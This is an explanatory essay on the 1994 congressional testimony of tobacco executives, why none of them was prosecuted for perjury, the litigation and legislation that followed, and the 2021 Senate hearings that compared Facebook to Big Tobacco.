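# The 1994 tobacco CEO hearing as a model for questioning technology and AI executives

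## What did the seven tobacco chiefs say under oath, and why was none prosecuted?

On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified under oath to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, had concluded in 1988 that it was. Within a month, the *New York Times* had published internal documents from one of the seven companies, whose top lawyer had called nicotine an addictive drug in 1963. The Justice Department then conducted a criminal investigation of the testimony and the industry's other statements for about five years, but charged none of the seven men. Legislators later invoked the hearing against social media companies, most prominently in 2021, and the comparison has since been extended to companies that build artificial intelligence.

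### The subcommittee, the invitation and the oath

The House does most of its detailed work in committees, which assign some subjects to subcommittees. The Committee on Energy and Commerce had a Subcommittee on Health and the Environment, which handled health legislation. The majority party in the House also holds the majority on these panels and supplies their chairs, so in 1994 the subcommittee's chair was a Democrat, Henry Waxman of California. A chair largely decides a hearing's subject and witnesses. House rules also let a committee or subcommittee vote to issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents, and a committee can delegate that power to a chair. The minority party can object, but it cannot subpoena anyone on its own.

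The seven executives apparently came by invitation, although *Cartoonists Take Up Smoking*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, says they appeared under subpoena. In *Nicotine and Tobacco*, a transcript put online by the public television series FRONTLINE, Donald Johnston of American Tobacco mentions "your letter inviting us to this hearing", and Andrew Tisch of Lorillard refers to Waxman's "invitational letter". Two weeks before the hearing, the Los Angeles Times (1994) described the executives as "being asked to testify" and reported that Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the subcommittee, would support a subpoena if they did not appear voluntarily.

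The threat made at the hearing was about documents, which may be where the confusion began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills*, James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds refused to hand over material he considered proprietary and was threatened with a subpoena. "You will submit the data," Waxman told him. The executives reluctantly agreed to turn over their animal research, notes and internal memoranda.

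The seven executives testified under oath, which congressional witnesses do not always do. In FRONTLINE's transcript, Waxman points them to a blue pamphlet on their rights and the limits of the subcommittee's power, reminds them that they may have a lawyer, and asks whether anyone objects to being sworn in, which nobody does. The oath exposed them to a charge of perjury, which means knowingly making a false statement of material fact under oath.

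### What Kessler had told the same subcommittee

The executives had come to answer the testimony that David Kessler, commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave on 25 March. The FDA can regulate a product as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body. For decades the agency had mostly left tobacco alone, because it lacked evidence of such intent and most people thought nicotine was an unavoidable part of the leaf. Kessler (1994) argued in *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes* that it was time to reconsider.

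Kessler's first claim was that nicotine met the usual tests of an addictive substance. People use it compulsively, often knowing the harm. It acts directly on the brain, and its effects reinforce further use. Laboratory animals will dose themselves with it, and do so less when another drug blocks its action. Of the 17 million Americans who tried to quit each year, more than 15 million failed. Almost half of smokers who had surgery for lung cancer started smoking again.

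Kessler's second claim, that companies appeared to control how much nicotine a cigarette contained, was more explosive, but his evidence for it was less complete. He read out patents for adding nicotine to tobacco and for moving it from one kind of leaf to another, and quoted a 1972 Philip Morris memo whose author advised colleagues to think of the cigarette "as a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine". FDA chemists had tested three varieties of one brand and found the highest concentration of nicotine in the one advertised by its maker as having the lowest yield. Kessler conceded that patents do not show what happens in a factory and that he did not have all the facts.

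Admitting that it sold an addictive substance would have made it harder for the industry to argue that cigarettes were not drugs. It would also have undercut the industry's standard defense in lawsuits, that smokers smoke because they choose to. The industry had already phrased its denial as a statement of belief. Kessler noted in March that several top tobacco officials had said they "do not believe that tobacco is addictive".

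### The arguments and the seven answers

Most of the executives read prepared statements before taking questions, though Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson skipped his because it was going into the record. William Campbell of Philip Morris compared cigarettes to coffee, saying that coffee contains caffeine and few people enjoy it without, yet nobody calls coffee drinkers drug addicts. James Johnston said Kessler's definition of addiction would make addicts of most people who drink coffee, cola or tea, since they feel a morning urge and go through a well-documented withdrawal. He conceded that smoking could be "habit-forming" for some people, as watching television can be. He also asked whether the members would rather board a plane whose pilot had just smoked a cigarette or one whose pilot had just drunk a couple of beers or snorted cocaine.

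The caffeine argument had some merit on withdrawal but was weaker against the rest of Kessler's definition, particularly the compulsive use of something the user knows to be harmful. Johnston had also compared cigarettes to Twinkies in his written and spoken testimony, and Waxman replied that Twinkies do not kill a single American a year.

Campbell also cited more than 40 million former smokers, 90 percent of whom had quit without outside help. He took these numbers from the 1988 Surgeon General's report, which had documented that nicotine is addictive. They are consistent with Kessler's figures because they count only successful quitters, and 40 million people can quit over the decades even if most attempts in any one year fail.

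The executives answered the charge of manipulating nicotine with plain factual claims. Campbell said that Philip Morris neither added nicotine to its cigarettes nor manipulated the level. He said that making reconstituted tobacco, a sheet material produced partly from stems and scraps, reduced the nicotine by 20 to 25 percent. Donald Johnston said that the alcohol used to carry American Tobacco's flavorings added three to five parts per million of nicotine, compared with 2 to 2.5 percent in the tobacco itself. Several executives said that their companies had never used the patents on Kessler's list. But the Los Angeles Times reported that all the executives acknowledged that blending different tobaccos could adjust nicotine concentrations, and that their companies blended tobaccos to suit different tastes.

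Waxman questioned the executives first, mostly about disease. Tisch stood by an earlier deposition in which he had said he did not believe that smoking causes cancer. He answered "I do, sir" when Waxman asked whether he understood how isolated he was from the entire scientific community.

Wyden questioned the executives next and wanted a yes or no from each man in turn. He asked, "Do you believe nicotine is not addictive?" His question already contained the word "believe", so the executives did not have to introduce it themselves.

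| Witness | Company | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| William Campbell | Philip Morris USA | "I believe nicotine is not addictive, yes." |
| James Johnston | R.J. Reynolds | "cigarettes and nicotine clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction"; he then added, "There is no intoxication." |
| Joseph Taddeo | U.S. Tobacco (smokeless tobacco only) | "I don't believe that nicotine or our products are addictive." |
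| Edward Horrigan | Liggett Group | "I believe nicotine is not addictive." |
| Andrew Tisch | Lorillard | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
| Thomas Sandefur | Brown & Williamson | "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." |
| Donald Johnston | American Tobacco | "And I, too, believe that nicotine is not addictive." |

The wording follows FRONTLINE's unofficial transcript, which marks some speakers with a question mark. Other versions differ slightly. *Testimony of the 7 CEOs of Big Tobacco*, on the website of Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, has James Johnston saying "classic definition", in the singular.

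Johnston was the only one who did not answer in terms of belief. He instead offered a definition under which an addictive drug has to intoxicate. This had some basis, since the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking had stopped short of calling nicotine addictive. Wyden cut him off with "We'll take that as a no". Taken literally, a "no" to Wyden's question would mean that Johnston did *not* believe nicotine was nonaddictive. Nobody in the room could have misunderstood him, but the ambiguity in the record would matter to a prosecutor.

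### The Brown & Williamson papers

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, sorted the company's documents and secretly copied them. He had about 4,000 pages by the time the firm fired him, according to Bergman and Zill's FRONTLINE article *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. The *New York Times* published some of the documents on 7 May 1994, 23 days after the executives testified, according to FRONTLINE's chronology *The Criminal Case*. On 12 May, Stanton Glantz, a researcher at the University of California, received a set from a sender who used the name "Mr. Butts". The trial lawyer Richard Scruggs hand-delivered copies to Waxman the same month.

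The most damaging line came from a memo about nicotine research that Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote on 17 July 1963: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998), in which the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids compared the testimony with the industry's internal documents, includes another admission. Charles Ellis, science adviser to Brown & Williamson's parent company, BAT, said at a 1962 BAT research conference: "Smoking is a habit of addiction."

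This was very strong evidence about the company but weaker evidence that the seven men had lied, though much of the public took it as proof that they had. Yeaman's memo shows what one lawyer thought in 1963. It does not by itself establish that Sandefur had read it or agreed with it three decades later, and it has no bearing on what Campbell or Tisch privately believed.

### Five years of investigation

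Martin Meehan, a Massachusetts Democrat and former prosecutor, and other members of Congress wrote to the Justice Department on 26 May 1994, asking it to examine the new evidence. The department opened an inquiry into possible perjury in July. On 14 December, Meehan sent Attorney General Janet Reno a 111-page memorandum, *Meehan Memo* (Meehan, 1994), making the case for a full investigation. He named ten company executives and scientists, including all seven chiefs, and recommended a grand jury, the panel of citizens that hears prosecutors' evidence in private and decides whether to indict. His list of possible crimes began with perjury and also included mail and wire fraud, false statements to federal agencies, conspiracy and racketeering.

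The department was not enthusiastic at first. Bergman and Zill describe a pro forma inquiry handled by prosecutors who happened to be between cases. Wigand changed that in November 1995, when he testified in a deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry that Sandefur, his former boss, had lied to Congress when he said he believed nicotine was not addictive. Wigand also described how the company used ammonia compounds to boost nicotine's effect and developed a tobacco plant, Y-1, with about twice the normal nicotine.

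By September 1996, about a dozen tobacco employees had received subpoenas to testify before a Washington grand jury, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Widens Tobacco Industry Inquiry*. That December, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Declines to File Charges in Tobacco Probe* reported that grand juries in Washington, Brooklyn and Manhattan were still examining the 1994 testimony, among other subjects. The executives denied any wrongdoing. In 1997 the FBI added a full-time squad of agents to the investigation.

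But by the spring of 1998 prosecutors had dropped the idea of perjury charges and were focusing on what Brown & Williamson had told the FDA about nicotine and the Y-1 plant. None of the seven executives still ran his company by then, and their successors had testified to another House panel in January. CBS News' *Liggett To Aid Tobacco Probe* reported that Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, had agreed to cooperate without immunity. The usual time limit for federal charges is five years, so prosecutors had until April 1999 to bring charges over statements made on 14 April 1994.

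On 22 September 1999, Reno announced a federal civil racketeering suit against the cigarette makers at a press conference. When a reporter asked about criminal investigations, David Ogden, the acting head of the Civil Division, replied that as he understood it none were open, according to the Department of Justice's transcript. The last line of that day's press release, the Department of Justice's *United States Sues Cigarette Companies to Recover Federal Health Care Costs* (1999), confirms this. Neither document gives a reason. The Associated Press' *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions* (1999) reported that the department was formally closing the investigation without charges, after several filing deadlines had passed over the summer.

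### Did the words "I believe" save them?

Many people think the executives escaped a perjury charge because they said "I believe". SourceWatch's tobacco editor, Anne Landman, gave this explanation in *Portal Talk:Tobacco* (2009), writing that in the United States "you cannot be punished for your beliefs".

This is legally wrong. The federal perjury statute, which Meehan quotes, applies to a witness who under oath states "any material matter which he does not believe to be true", so the witness's belief is at issue in every case under it. A witness who swears to a belief he does not hold has sworn falsely. Prosecutors have won perjury cases against witnesses who falsely swore that they could not remember, which is also a claim about one's own state of mind.

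The wording of the testimony affected what evidence prosecutors would need. If Sandefur had sworn that Brown & Williamson owned no laboratory, a property deed would have proved the statement false, and a jury could have inferred from his job that he knew it. But he swore only to what he believed about nicotine. The scientific consensus did not settle whether he was lying, because people can reject a consensus, and Tisch had just told Waxman that he did. Prosecutors would have needed something close to a private admission. They had Wigand as a witness against Sandefur, but federal courts do not allow a conviction under this statute on the uncorroborated word of one witness, and insiders were scarce. One investigator told Bergman and Zill that the Mafia produced more informants than tobacco did. Any of the seven could also have claimed to use "addictive" as James Johnston did, to describe a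 drug that intoxicates.

*Bronston v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973, also protected Johnston. Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone into bankruptcy. A creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he answered that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he did not mention that he had also had a personal account in Switzerland for nearly five years. The Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction. It held that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness means to mislead, and that the questioner must notice the evasion and press for a straight reply. Johnston's remark about classic definitions was arguably an answer of this kind, and Wyden, short of time, supplied the "no" himself.

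*Bronston* protects the other six much less, because they answered the question directly. Wyden's wording protected them instead. If he had asked each man whether his company's own scientists had ever concluded that nicotine was addictive, documents could have contradicted the replies, though a witness could still have pleaded ignorance.

The obvious fallback was a charge of making false statements to the government, which does not require an oath. Meehan had proposed this charge for the testimony to Congress. In May 1995, the Supreme Court held in *Hubbard v. United States* that the statute did not cover statements to the courts, and its reasoning also excluded statements to Congress. Congress extended the law to its own investigations in 1996, but the change did not apply to testimony from 1994. The law still covered statements to the FDA.

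No prosecutor publicly explained the decision not to bring charges. The best evidence for the popular account is a sentence in Bergman and Zill, who wrote that the task force abandoned perjury because of "the difficulty of prosecuting anyone for their 'belief'". They name no source. Their explanation fits the law well enough and is probably right about the perjury charge, but it cannot account for why the whole inquiry collapsed. *Justice Reverses*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* report by Cloud, Fairclough and Davis (1999), lists other setbacks. A judge had denied the government certain Brown & Williamson documents. Philip Morris scientists, testifying with immunity, had told the grand jury little. Several prosecutors were uneasy about charging companies with false statements to the FDA, which had no authority over the industry when the companies made them.

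The rest of the sworn testimony also counts against the "I believe" theory. Campbell had told the subcommittee in his opening statement, without hedging, that "cigarette smoking is not addictive". He also denied that Philip Morris manipulated nicotine, a claim about what happened in his company's own factories, and James Johnston made much the same claim for R.J. Reynolds. Prosecutors brought no charges over those statements either.

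## Did the testimony change what tobacco companies did?

By itself the testimony changed very little. The big companies kept denying that nicotine was addictive for about three more years, and teenage smoking kept rising. The eventual limits came from state attorneys general, a federal judge and Congress, who could all draw on the 1994 hearing but may not have needed it. The companies' statements, their behavior and the limits forced on them changed at different times, so this section covers them separately.

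### What the companies said

Liggett gave way first, settling with a group of states in March 1997 and admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. The larger companies followed once they needed legal protection that only Congress could grant. On 20 June 1997 they and the attorneys general announced a $368.5 billion deal under which the industry would pay the states, accept marketing limits and gain protection from most future lawsuits.

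Senators wanted a confession before approving the deal. *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes a Judiciary Committee hearing six days later. Edward Kennedy read out one of the deal's warning labels, "Cigarettes cause cancer", and asked the industry's lawyer, Meyer Koplow, whether he agreed. Koplow said he was not in a position to give a precise answer. Orrin Hatch, the committee's chairman, concluded that the executives would have to come and admit that nicotine is addictive. Joseph Biden said he was unlikely to vote for any settlement in which the executives did not admit they had lied.

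Tobacco executives began to acknowledge the harms of smoking. By August, Steven Goldstone, who ran R.J. Reynolds' parent company, had reportedly said he had always believed that smoking plays a part in causing lung cancer (Dold, 1998, *The Year in Science*). On 29 January 1998, Goldstone and the heads of four other companies testified to the House Commerce Committee, the parent of Waxman's old subcommittee. Kellman, in *Tobacco Executives Clear The Air Admit Nicotine Addictive, Push For Settlement*, reported that Goldstone, Laurence Tisch of Lorillard's parent company and the head of U.S. Tobacco all agreed that nicotine was addictive. Goldstone and Tisch also said that smoking plays a role in lung cancer. In 1994 Tisch's son Andrew, then the head of Lorillard, had told Waxman that he did not believe smoking did so.

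Nick Brookes of Brown & Williamson would not concede that nicotine was addictive, despite his company's leaked 1963 memo. He also told the committee that the industry could not agree to any legislation without protection from civil suits.

*Tobacco Industry Statements in the Department of Justice Lawsuit* (Waxman, 2002) tested how far the new candor went. Waxman's minority staff on another House committee read hundreds of pages filed in the federal racketeering case by five companies: Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard, Brown & Williamson and its affiliate British American Tobacco. Government lawyers had asked each company to list the diseases it had concluded that smoking causes, and to admit or deny that nicotine is addictive and that second-hand smoke causes disease in some people. The staff thought the answers were a better test than anything on a corporate website because a court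 can punish a company for answering falsely.

Four of the five companies failed to admit that nicotine is addictive. Only Philip Morris accepted outright that smoking causes disease, while the other four still questioned or qualified the claim. All five denied that second-hand smoke causes disease.

Three of the companies can be followed from the 1998 hearing to the filings:

| Company | January 1998, on whether nicotine is addictive | Filings reviewed in 2002 |
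|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | "Yes, under the terms that people use today" | Smoking, or the nicotine in it, is addictive "as that term is commonly used today" |
| Lorillard | "It would be" | Smoking "can be addictive"; too little information to admit or deny that nicotine is |
| Brown & Williamson | "I personally would not use that term" | Nicotine "can be addictive" as the Surgeon General defined addiction in 1988 |

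Lorillard had backed away from what the head of its parent company said under oath, while Brown & Williamson had become the only one of the five companies to make the admission.

The staff, who worked for the industry's best-known opponent in Congress, scored strictly. They counted R.J. Reynolds' answer as a failure to admit, though it reads like a grudging yes. British American Tobacco accepted that smoking causes lung cancer "in the most simple and commonly understood sense", but the staff put it among the four because it added that science had not established the mechanism. Lawyers habitually hedge in filings of this kind. By 2002 none of the five companies flatly denied that smoking was addictive, which is a real change from 1994.

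Other answers are harder to excuse. Philip Morris admitted that smoking is addictive but denied that nicotine is, without explaining what else smokers get addicted to. The companies hardly hedged about second-hand smoke. They disagreed with the Surgeon General's 1986 finding that it was hazardous.

Philip Morris had barely changed its wording on nicotine levels either. William Campbell told Congress in 1994 that the company did not "independently 'control'" the nicotine in its products, and eight years later its lawyers denied that the company "independently 'controls'" it. The word "independently" probably mattered, because a manufacturer that sets nicotine by choosing the blend and the filter can say that it never sets nicotine independently of everything else. William Farone, formerly the company's director of applied research, had described those methods to the FDA in 1996.

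### How they behaved

Marketing to young people is the best test of the companies' conduct, because their executives had made a promise about it. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds testified in 1994, "We do not market to children, and we will not," a statement that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids compared with the company's internal documents. He also said the company did not survey anyone under 18. In January 1998, Waxman sent the Commerce Committee documents from a California lawsuit that included a 1976 survey of more than 11,000 teenagers aged 14 to 17. Johnston had spoken in the present tense, so the survey does not strictly contradict him, but it is hard to reconcile with the impression he gave.

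At the time of the hearing, R.J. Reynolds was still advertising Camel cigarettes with a cartoon, Joe Camel. In a 1991 paper that Waxman's staff cite, DiFranza and colleagues estimated that the campaign had raised Camel's share of illegal cigarette sales to teenagers from 0.5 to 32.8 percent in three years. The company retired Joe Camel in July 1997, three years after the hearing and weeks after the Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint.

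Teenagers kept taking up smoking. Waxman told the House in July 1995 that smoking among 13- and 14-year-olds had risen 30 percent in three years. In 1997, 36.4 percent of high school students smoked, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026).

Even the 1998 settlement, which banned marketing to minors, did not end that marketing at once. King and Siegel found in 2001 that the industry's magazine advertising in 2000 had reached more than 80 percent of young Americans, an average of 17 times each. In June 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for continuing to target children with magazine advertising. Two months earlier, the company had told the government's lawyers that it knew of no marketing program since 1954 that had targeted people under 18.

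By 2019, American cigarette consumption had dropped by more than half since 1998, and only 6 percent of high school students smoked. Nautilus credits the settlement, and this is partly right because it raised cigarette prices and removed much of their advertising. But consumption per head had been declining since the decade after the Surgeon General's 1964 report. States also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking indoors after 1998, and by 2019 many teenagers were vaping instead.

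### What courts and Congress forced on them

On 23 May 1994, 39 days after the hearing, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, filed the first health-related lawsuit by a government agency against the tobacco industry. Smokers had been suing for decades. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms' Top Threat* (1996), they had never collected damages because the industry's standard defense, that smokers choose to smoke, had always worked.

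Moore's idea was to sue for the state's own losses. Mississippi spent about $100 million a year treating poor people and state employees with smoking-related illnesses, and the state had never chosen to smoke. *State Recoupment Actions*, by Moore and Mikhail, explains this as a claim for unjust enrichment, because the industry had caused a public health crisis and kept money it should have spent on it, leaving taxpayers to pay. The state did not have to prove each smoker's case separately. The companies answered that smokers who die early save the state money on their old age, to which Minnesota's attorney general responded, "How sick can you get!" They also argued that states already collected cigarette taxes.

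A Mississippi judge let the suit proceed in February 1995. By August 1996 nine other states had filed their own, and Minnesota had obtained more than 10 million pages of industry documents.

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule that treated cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, barred sales to anyone under 18 and restricted advertising that reached children. The companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down five to four, holding that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, and that Congress had plainly not wanted a ban. David Kessler's evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels could not resolve this conflict.

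In 1998, a bill from Senator John McCain would have made the 1997 deal much tougher, requiring the companies to pay $516 billion over 25 years and giving them far less protection from lawsuits. The companies withdrew their support in April and campaigned against the bill. On 17 June its supporters won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 needed to end debate. More than four years after the hearing, Congress had passed no law to regulate cigarettes.

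On 23 November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue annual payments after that. The other four states, including Mississippi, had already settled separately for about $40 billion. The agreement banned cartoons, billboards, advertising on public transport and clothing with cigarette logos. It also shut down the industry's lobbying and research bodies and required the companies to put their internal documents online. It did not require the states to spend the money on preventing smoking, and most states spent most of it on other things. Smokers paid for much of the settlement, because Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as it was signed.

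The federal racketeering case, filed in 1999, went to Judge Gladys Kessler, who is no relation to the FDA commissioner. The government had charged the executives' sworn April 1994 denials of nicotine manipulation as two acts of fraud. The companies replied that their chiefs had only given opinions, and that witnesses before a legislature have absolute immunity from civil suits. Kessler (2004), in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, rejected both arguments at that stage. She held that the immunity covers defamation but not fraud, and that whether the executives had believed their own opinions was a question for trial.

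The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Kessler found that the companies had run an illegal enterprise to deceive smokers about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and marketing to the young. In 2009 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*.

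The appeals court's treatment of intent helps explain why this case succeeded after the perjury inquiry had failed. The judges wrote that if a company's research shows that smoking is addictive, its internal memos acknowledge this, and its chief executive then denies it in public, a court may infer that the executive meant to deceive, even if the memos never reached him. Reckless disregard for the truth was also enough to establish intent. Because the case was civil, the government did not have to prove its claims beyond a reasonable doubt.

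The final judgment does not seem to have relied on the 1994 testimony itself. Judge Kessler ultimately excluded six of the alleged acts, all of them testimony to Congress, because the First Amendment protects petitions to the government. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit does not identify the hearings, but the two acts from 1994 were very likely among the six. The court found so much other evidence of fraud that it did not need to decide whether she was right to exclude them.

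The penalties were also smaller than the findings might suggest. The appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the government could not use racketeering law to take the companies' past profits. Judge Kessler banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to run corrective statements. CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported that the original order required a year of weekly prime-time television commercials and full-page advertisements in 35 newspapers. Because of the companies' appeals, the statements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. They disclosed that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had designed cigarettes to create and sustain addiction. Liggett was exempt because Judge Kessler found that it had left the conspiracy when it admitted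 the truth and helped the government.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009. The agency can now regulate ingredients and marketing, and it can order companies to reduce nicotine, though not to zero. Waxman had said at the 1998 hearing, "We don't need the tobacco industry's blessing to do this," but Philip Morris ended up supporting the act. Its main rivals opposed it and called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Their objection had some merit, because a company with about half the market has less to fear from advertising limits than competitors trying to win its customers.

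Cigarettes still have no nicotine limit in 2026. In January 2025, nearly 31 years after David Kessler's testimony, the FDA proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco. Donald Johnston said in 1994 that tobacco contains 20 to 25 milligrams of nicotine per gram. On that figure, the proposal would remove more than 95 percent of the nicotine. Manufacturers would have two years to comply after a final rule.

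### How much of this goes back to the hearing?

The strongest argument for the hearing is that it put the industry's position on the public record, under oath, just before documents contradicted it. The Los Angeles Times reported that Moore and the other attorneys general alleged a conspiracy that began in 1953, and that they cited the testimony as evidence that it was still going on. The testimony was also useful in the racketeering case, because the law requires at least two illegal acts within ten years of each other, and the government wanted to show that the fraud had never stopped.

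The hearing was also memorable. Moore and Mikhail wrote in 1996 that the image of the executives testifying was "indelibly marked in the minds of the American public", although they misdated the hearing to May. They were suing the industry at the time, so they had reason to exaggerate. But the senators who demanded a confession in 1997 were plainly still angry about the denials.

That anger may have done some harm. The 1997 deal included larger payments than the states eventually got, and federal powers over tobacco that Congress didn't grant for another 12 years. Moore begged the senators to pass it quickly, warning that the states could win every lawsuit and still not secure its public health measures. The deal had serious flaws, including language that would have made it hard for the FDA to reduce nicotine. It failed mostly over money and legal protection, but the memory of 1994 also made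 it harder for politicians to vote for anything the industry wanted.

The timing suggests that the hearing did little to prompt the lawsuits. The FDA's inquiry and the copying of the Brown & Williamson papers both came before it, and Richard Scruggs, who brought Waxman a set of the papers, helped devise Mississippi's suit. Lawyers in Louisiana had already filed a suit on behalf of tens of millions of addicted smokers in March 1994. Moore's lawyers are unlikely to have invented a new legal theory and drafted a complaint in the 39 days after the hearing. Their central argument, that the state had not chosen to smoke, also did not depend on anything the executives said.

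Plaintiffs would also have had plenty of other denials to use without the hearing, because the industry had been publishing them since 1954. A Philip Morris chief had said in a deposition that cigarettes were no more addictive than Gummi Bears, and a Tobacco Institute official had compared smokers to chocoholics on television. The documents showing what the companies knew were much harder to replace, and the states got most of them through court orders. In 1997, Biden credited the lawsuits, telling Moore that he had "done such a good job" of exposing the companies as liars.

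Waxman could not follow up either, because Republicans won the House in November 1994 and he lost the chair in January. The new chairman of the full committee, Thomas Bliley, represented Richmond, Virginia, a center of cigarette manufacturing. In February 1996, according to the Congressional Record, a senator complained that there was little chance of House hearings on tobacco under Bliley. Waxman was left making speeches on the House floor. Bliley presided over the 1998 hearing, by which time the industry needed Congress more than the other way around. Waxman became chairman of the full committee in January 2009, and the tobacco bill he introduced in March became law in June.

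## What followed when senators compared Facebook with Big Tobacco?

Senators compared Facebook with the tobacco industry at two hearings in the fall of 2021. Five years later, Congress does not appear to have enacted the main bill that followed. Lawsuits have brought more results. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded damages to a young woman, and 47 states won up to $17.1 billion and changes to Instagram from Facebook's parent company. Most of this stems from internal documents rather than testimony.

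### Two hearings in six days

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research, including studies of how the company's Instagram app affected teenagers. The employee who had copied the files also took them to Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the Senate's consumer protection subcommittee.

On 30 September the subcommittee questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety. According to Rev's transcript, *Facebook Head of Safety Testimony on Mental Health Effects* (2021), Blumenthal said the company "has taken big tobacco's playbook" by hiding its research on addiction and harm. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, called Instagram "that first childhood cigarette meant to get teens hooked early". Davis disagreed with the comparison and said Facebook's products enrich teenagers' lives and connect them with friends and family, before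 Markey cut her off.

The employee, Frances Haugen, testified on 5 October. She had been the lead product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team. Blumenthal opened by saying that "Facebook and big tech are facing a big tobacco moment", according to Rev's *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies on Children & Social Media Use* (2021). As Connecticut's attorney general in the 1990s, he had helped lead the states' lawsuits against the cigarette makers. The moment he described came during that litigation, not at the 1994 hearing, when the states learned of files showing that the companies knew their product caused cancer and had concealed the research.

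Haugen also made the comparison, saying that the government acted once it realized tobacco companies were hiding the harm they caused, although Congress took until 2009 to do so. She added that when cigarette makers claimed filters made smoking safer, outside scientists could test and refute the claim, but nobody outside Facebook could examine its systems in the same way. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, endorsed the analogy, according to Just Security's *A Whistleblower's Testimony*. So did Stanton Glantz, the researcher who had received the Brown & Williamson papers from "Mr. Butts". In *Facebook IS like Big Tobacco* (Glantz, 2021), he argued that Facebook's growth depended on children and that the company denied recruiting them while knowing that hundreds of thousands were on its apps.

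In 2021 the senators already had documents, so they could ask what the witness knew, whereas in 1994 the damaging papers came out only after the executives had testified. Amy Klobuchar asked Davis three times whether she had been aware of the body-image findings before the *Journal* published them, and the third time Davis said yes. Ron Wyden's question in 1994 had produced no such admission. But unlike the 1994 witnesses, Davis did not run her company, and Blumenthal complained that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had gone sailing.

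Facebook's closest equivalent to the 1994 denials was in a letter. In August, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had asked Zuckerberg whether Facebook's research had ever found that its products harmed young people's mental health. The company replied that it was not aware of a consensus about how much screen time is too much. Blumenthal called this "simply untrue". The reply was probably true if read literally, but it answered a question the senators had not asked. James Johnston had done much the same with his "classic definitions" of addiction.

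### What Facebook's research showed

In the most quoted finding, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Blackburn added that 66 percent of teenage girls on Instagram and 40 percent of boys experienced "negative social comparison". Blumenthal quoted researchers who wrote that teenagers had an "addict's narrative" about their use.

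Davis's main defense was a survey of teenagers who said they were struggling with one or more of 12 problems, such as loneliness, anxiety and eating disorders. On 11 of the 12, girls with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. The exception was body image, the subject of the finding that had alarmed the senators. Boys were more likely to say that Instagram helped on all 12.

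Davis was right that senators had been careless with the numbers. Klobuchar said Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls, but the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems. Markey said 6 percent of American teenage users traced their desire to kill themselves to Instagram, but the *Journal* had reported 6 percent of teenagers who had suicidal thoughts. Davis put the figure at about 0.5 percent, apparently of everyone surveyed, so her number and the *Journal*'s could both be correct.

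Davis also said the research was "not causal", which is fair, since the surveys asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them. But her 11 out of 12 figure relied on the same kind of answer, so it is no more reliable as evidence that Instagram helps them. She would not commit to releasing all the research. The documents are good evidence that Facebook's own researchers were worried and had told the company so, but much weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram does.

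### Is social media like cigarettes?

The best scholarly objection to the comparison is that the harm from technology appears to be much smaller. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both psychologists at Oxford, analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. In one of the surveys, eating potatoes regularly had a similar association with well-being. Smoking, by contrast, multiplies the risk of lung cancer 15 to 30 times. Some teenagers also plausibly benefit from Instagram, whereas no amount of smoking is good for the lungs.

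Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in 2022 that this average hides the problem because it combines boys with girls and social media with television. When they looked only at girls and social media, they found a considerably stronger link with poor mental health. This link is still a correlation, and unhappy girls may simply spend more time on their phones.

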